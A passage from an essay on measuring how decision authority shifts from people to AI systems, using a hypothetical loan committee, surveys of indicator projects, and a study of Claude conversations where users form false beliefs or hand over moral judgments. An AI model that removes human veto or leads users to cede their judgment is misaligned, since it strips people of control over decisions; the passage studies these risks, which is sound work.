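A hypothetical loan committee shows how losing decision authority differs from losing jobs. Five people vote, and three votes approve a loan. The bank replaces two members with AI systems that always vote together. The systems still need one person's vote to approve a loan, so the three remaining people can block any loan they all oppose. The bank then replaces a third person with another system that votes with the first two. Now the AI systems can approve or refuse any loan against the wishes of both remaining people. The second round of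 replacements removed the human veto, although it cut fewer jobs than the first.

Other projects collect data that is less directly about decisions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public figures on AI investment, firms' adoption of AI, robots, the energy used by computing and shifts in employment to support its claim that economic activity is spreading from people to software and machines. A company could score highly on all of these measures and still have a person judge each important case. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that monitors indicators for the economy, culture and society, depends on data that others publish.

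*Who's in Charge?* is one of the few attempts to measure disempowerment itself. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. Some users, for example, asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In conversations that users rated, the moderate and severe forms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the researchers usually could not see what users did afterward. They distinguish this kind of disempowerment from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so their figures cannot replace the missing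 measures of institutions.

There is also no agreed scale for combining these measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but only as shorthand. It does not calibrate the number or set a threshold below which people count as disempowered. An index that averaged the labor share, AI spending and automated decisions would depend heavily on the weights its designers chose. Separate figures for each sector would be easier to interpret, but companies hold most of the records. The EU's moderation reports exist because a law requires them, but banks and insurers have no general duty to publish how many cases software decides without a person or how long their staff spend on the rest.
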